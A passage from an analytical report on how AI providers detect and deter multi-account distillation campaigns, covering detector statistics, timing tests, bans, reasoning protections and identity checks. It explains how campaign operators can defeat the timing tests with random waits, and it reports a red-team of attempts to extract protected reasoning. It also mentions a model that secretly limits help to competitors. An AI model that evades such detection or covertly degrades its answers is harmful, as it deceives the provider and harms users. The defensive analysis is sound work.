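With 2,000 colluding accounts, the odds that any given account is colluding are 1 to 499 before an alarm. If the detector catches 90% of colluding accounts and falsely flags 0.1% of the others, an alarm multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The odds become about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance that the flagged account is colluding.

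The provider can add a second piece of evidence to the formula. If a payment check links half of the colluding accounts but only 1% of the innocent ones, the odds that a linked account is colluding rise by a factor of 50, to 90 to 1. The provider could then act against the linked accounts, which would include 900 colluding accounts and about 10 innocent ones, and keep investigating the rest. This works only if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, but both would flag a company that runs a benchmark from several accounts on one card.

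Repeated testing adds false alarms. A detector that runs weekly with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 5% of innocent accounts at least once in a year if its errors were independent. In practice, it would probably flag fewer innocent accounts, but flag the same ones repeatedly.

Anthropic's own figure is a false-positive rate "below 0.1%", but sources disagree about what it measures. Khilar took it to describe bans. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes it to a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. 许's reading seems more likely, because Anthropic charges for blocked requests only if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and that rule makes sense only for a rate per request. If so, the figure doesn't measure how many innocent accounts the company bans. A customer who sends 1,000 requests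 would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent and the rate were exactly 0.1%.

### Review and appeals

A provider rarely learns for certain whether a flagged account was colluding. Reviewers mostly see the same prompts and payment records that the detector used, so they may repeat its mistakes. Staff can run fake campaigns to measure recall, but only for the tactics they think of. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, they would have to verify that about 3,000 accounts are innocent and find that the detector had flagged none of them.

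Staff at Tuenti, the Spanish social network, needed about ten seconds to judge an account. Reading an API customer's prompts and checking that its business exists will take far longer. At 20 minutes each, the 2,798 accounts flagged in the table's second row would take about 930 hours. Reviewing linked accounts as one case reduces the work and makes it easier to spot ordinary explanations, such as a company that has spread one job over several keys.

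Appeals catch some of the remaining mistakes. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and overturned about 1,700, or 3.3%. That rate is a poor estimate of how many bans were wrong, because some innocent people never appeal, some operators do, and the company judged its own decisions. An appeal can also take too long to help. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" and reinstated with an apology 11 days later.

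The same article, from a Chinese technology outlet, collected users' reports of a wave of OpenAI bans on November 8. Many reports involved resold credits, shared subscriptions or relays, but others came from people who said they had used only their own accounts. Some had received no email about the ban. OpenAI had made no statement, and outsiders could not verify the users' claims. Banned users lost access to their saved prompts and unfinished client work, so a provider that bans on uncertain evidence should at least let people export their data.

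### Slowing a group to see where its work goes

Khilar proposed an active test in which the provider slows a flagged group of accounts during randomly chosen periods. If the group belongs to a campaign, the campaign's software may move the delayed work to other accounts. The test doesn't need a threshold learned from past traffic, because the provider creates the change itself.

In this invented example, the provider slows the group during three randomly chosen weeks out of six. It also counts similar queries from accounts outside the group.

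| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group slowed? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Similar queries from other accounts | 100 | 130 | 126 | 104 | 98 | 128 |

The other accounts averaged 128 queries in the slowed weeks and about 101 in the rest. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the provider calculates the difference for every possible choice of slowed weeks. There are 20 ways to pick three weeks out of six, and the actual choice gives the largest difference.

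If the other accounts had not reacted to the slowdown, their six weekly counts would have been the same whichever weeks the provider slowed. The 20 possible choices of three weeks were equally likely, so the chance of picking the three busiest was 1 in 20. This holds even if a homework deadline or a news story caused the busy weeks, because the provider chose at random. Slowing six weeks out of twelve would give 924 possible choices and lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.1%.

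Khilar simulated the test on WildChat traffic. The error rate stayed at the intended level even as the traffic changed, and in every run the test caught campaigns that reassigned their delayed work. In 82% to 98% of runs, it also flagged an honest team using failover, software that switches to a spare account when one slows down. This is consistent with the exact error rate, which covers only accounts that do not react to the delay, whereas the team's accounts did react, for an innocent reason.

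The test also takes almost three months, because it runs for twelve weekly periods. During that time, any honest customers in the group get worse service and a real campaign continues. One of Khilar's simulated campaigns could send almost 20,000 queries in that time if the slowdown did not reduce its total, and the student model gained 15.9 percentage points from 10,000. Shorter periods would speed up the test, but a provider would have to check that campaigns move their work that quickly.

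### Delaying the ends of answers

A second test needs only minutes. It works only on closed loops, in which a worker's next request waits for the previous answer. Khilar tested it as follows:

1. For each request, the provider tosses a secret virtual coin. If it lands heads, the provider holds back the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds.
2. The provider looks for requests that start on other suspect accounts within a second of the model finishing the answer, and records how long after the finish they start.
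3. It subtracts the average time after tails from the average time after heads. If the accounts share workers, the requests after heads start later.
4. It reassigns heads and tails at random many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

Unrelated customers also start requests during that second, which dilutes the effect. If half of the starts come from the workers being tested, the average difference is 0.5 × 150 = 75 milliseconds. The strength of the evidence after *n* answers is about

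z = difference × √*n* / (2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded times. With σ at 0.204 seconds, z reaches 4 after about 470 answers, or four minutes at two answers a second.

Khilar ran the test on the same simulated groups as the other timing tests. The table gives the z-scores.

| Group | Normal server | Overloaded server |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, random choice of account | 14.2 | 16.0 |
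| Campaign, shared counter | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| Honest company, random choice of account | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Campaign, shared counter and random waits of up to 6 seconds | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Relay that uses its accounts in turn | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| One steady worker per account | −1.9 | −0.2 |

The test was well calibrated. In each run, none of 50 groups of simulated independent users had a p-value below 0.01. But the test can't distinguish an honest company from a campaign, and it misses relays, which run open loops.

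Operators can also defeat the test easily. Random waits of up to two seconds removed the effect in a 36-minute trial. The waits slowed each worker by 25%, but an operator can make up for this by adding workers. A program can also detect a delay at the end of an answer, because 150 milliseconds is much longer than the usual gap of about 25 milliseconds between pieces of the answer. It can then subtract the delay before sending its next request. Spreading the delay across the whole answer made it almost impossible to detect in a single request, and the test still gave z-scores of 11 to 13 for campaigns that did not add waits.

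Customers lose about 76 milliseconds per answer on average. A person reading the reply wouldn't notice, because the text is already on the screen. Khilar recommends delaying only accounts already under suspicion. The provider must choose them from earlier data, before it tosses any coins, or the p-values will no longer be exact. It also needs a stricter p-value threshold when it tests many groups, because about one in 1,000 innocent groups will have a p-value below 0.001 by chance.

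The delay is the better test to try first because it hardly affects innocent customers. A positive result from either test is a reason to check whether the accounts have a known common owner, which billing records will often show.

### Banning one account or the whole network

Once a provider is confident that accounts belong to a campaign, it can ban each one as it finds it or wait and ban the whole network at once. Banning accounts individually stops them sooner, but an operator who loses 5 accounts out of 500 can compare them with the rest and change whatever gave them away.

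OpenAI bans networks of coordinated accounts. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of that document, OpenAI closes thousands or even tens of thousands of such accounts a week. The company wants to leave those who copy its models with less data, higher costs and slower progress.

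Waiting also has a drawback, because the accounts can keep sending requests. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, a two-hour delay would have let through about 250,000. The expansion method from the section on timing needs 10 to 20 minutes of traffic, or about 20,000 to 40,000 requests at that rate, which seems acceptable if it finds more of the network. The method might still miss a reserve pool like Alibaba's, because accounts that send no requests leave no timing to compare.

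Banning a whole network of accounts at once also makes mistakes larger. If 5% of the accounts in a network of 500 were included by mistake, one decision shuts out 25 innocent customers. They could include someone whose home connection forwarded a campaign's traffic, so the provider should require more than one kind of link to the network before banning each account. If a customer's API key was stolen, the provider can cancel the key and leave the account open.

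### Making answers less useful

A provider can also reduce what a campaign learns, even if it hasn't identified any of the campaign's accounts. Copiers particularly want the model's reasoning, and tests by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest why. 许 reports that in Anthropic's experiment, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while a model trained on summaries scored 71.8%. In OpenAI's experiment, training on full reasoning generally produced better results on cybersecurity tests, but after some further training, the summary-trained model did better when both models had little computing time per problem.

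Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict how customers can reuse protected reasoning. Customers using Anthropic API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation with certain models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning works only for the organisation that requested it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models discard reasoning if a customer changes the conversation that produced it. These rules block attempts to extract a model's earlier reasoning by moving or altering the conversation. Older Anthropic accounts are exempt from the editing rule, so relay operators may now pay more for them.

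OpenAI measured the effect by having six AI models attack its defences:

| What the attacking models tried to obtain | Success against GPT-6 Astra, old defences | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reasoning from an earlier turn | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Protected reasoning from the current turn | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is strong evidence of protection against attacks like those OpenAI tried. But real operators can make many more attempts, and if 0.2% of a million succeeded, they would still collect 2,000 reasoning traces. Anthropic therefore discourages repeated attempts by giving persistent accounts lower usage limits and, since September 24, by again charging for the requests it blocks.

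Anthropic's claim of a 90% to 99% reduction also concerns reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". Distillers who train on ordinary answers may have lost much less. The measures also coincided with tens of thousands of bans, so the figure isn't enough to tell how much either contributed.

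These defences cost the provider money and inconvenience honest customers. Some developers had to change their software, and a few customers pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. Anthropic also gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which it called meaningful revenue. A provider that does nothing keeps this income, at least until a competitor releases the copied model.

The provider can also alter its answers. ADAGE, a 2025 defence for graph neural networks, tracks how much of the underlying data a customer's queries cover and distorts the answers more as coverage grows. An ordinary customer usually asks about a few areas of the data, while someone copying the model needs nearly all of them. But if the provider measures coverage separately for each account, 50 accounts can each ask about 2% of the data and receive almost undistorted answers. The provider therefore has to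 link the accounts first and then measure their coverage together.

Khilar describes a method Diao and colleagues proposed in 2026 as seeded generation that degrades distillation through many accounts. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so a copier who asks one question from 100 accounts gets 100 varied answers to learn from. In one simple form of seeding, the provider calculates the random choices from a secret key and the question, so all 100 accounts receive the same answer, which is still one the model could normally give. The provider doesn't have to accuse anyone, but this seeding gives little protection against a copier who asks 100 different questions.

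Distorting answers secretly is harder to justify. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing competing models without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its safeguards against distillation, however, are visible to users. Secret limits give operators of fake accounts no feedback, but innocent customers who receive worse answers can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Because single alarms are so uncertain, a visible refusal is better for anyone the provider has not investigated.

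### Identity checks

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic tightened verification for its education, security research and start-up programmes, which operators had exploited most often. According to 机器之心, OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card.

If the provider checks identity only on flagged accounts, most customers never face a check. In the earlier example with 64% precision, suppose 95% of the innocent flagged accounts pass the check and 10% of the colluding ones do. The provider would then close 1,620 colluding accounts and 50 innocent ones, which raises precision to 97%. These pass rates are invented, and colluding accounts would pass more often if their operator bought real people's documents. The check could also miss stolen accounts, because the real owner could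 pass it while the thief still has access.

OpenAI's new usage policies, which took effect on November 20, require companies that resell access to its models to obtain approval. This could help with a weakness of every method that looks for shared infrastructure, which is that legitimate accounts can share it too. If a provider knows that hundreds of similar accounts come from an approved reseller, its investigators can concentrate on groups without an innocent explanation. A provider could also let large customers declare in advance that several keys belong together.

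### Sharing between providers

Banning accounts on one platform may only redirect a campaign's requests, since Anthropic found that relays also use the cloud platforms that resell Claude. 许 reports that Anthropic published its defences partly to persuade other developers and platforms to adopt them, because campaign operators will otherwise choose the least protected service. OpenAI also plans to share its methods with other companies.

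Sharing detection methods is safer than sharing lists of suspects. If one company wrongly lists a customer, that person could lose access to several services at once, and the companies might mistake each other's copied entries for independent confirmation. A shared list should therefore record which company made the original finding and on what evidence, and its entries should expire. Entries for home IP addresses need to expire within days, because internet service providers reassign the addresses. Entries for a distinctive prompt template or connection fingerprint can stay useful for longer, until the people running the fake accounts notice and change their software.

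### Do bans raise the attacker's cost?

A ban costs an operator the price of a replacement account and the time needed to set it up. The cost per request is therefore

price of an account / requests sent before the ban

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index lists an American price of $0.26 per phone verification. At that price and the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, banning an account after two hours would add about a third of a cent to the cost of each request.

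If every account had lasted only two hours, Alibaba would have needed about 2.1 million accounts to make its 151 million requests, and verifying those accounts would have cost about $545,000. Verifying 3,500 accounts that lasted the full three months would have cost about $900. Fast bans would therefore have made verification about 600 times more expensive, but a company of Alibaba's size could still have afforded it.

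Finding enough accounts could be the greater obstacle. On its busiest day, the campaign would have needed about 42,000 new accounts, and detectors like WeChat's are built to catch registrations on that scale. The operator could send fewer requests through each account, as Moonshot's relay did, but would then have to keep many more accounts open at once.

These estimates assume that the provider catches every account within two hours, but Anthropic says only that it often does. The quick replacement of banned accounts in February and Alibaba's reserve pool suggest that bans had not made accounts scarce by then. OpenAI's weekly totals look less impressive given that replacing 10,000 accounts costs about $2,600 at the American price.

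Providers have to ban people who abuse free trials even sooner. Each trial includes about $8 of computing, and an operator recovers the price of a phone verification after using about 3% of it, so a ban halfway through still leaves a large profit. Releasing the free allowance in small amounts would help more than banning the account later.

The Cambridge prices cover only the text-message check. An account with a working payment card, a verified identity or a long history should cost more, particularly if providers treat old accounts more leniently. A provider could track these prices by regularly buying accounts on its own service from the sellers that supply relays. If the price stays the same after the provider tightens enforcement, the new measures have probably cost operators little.
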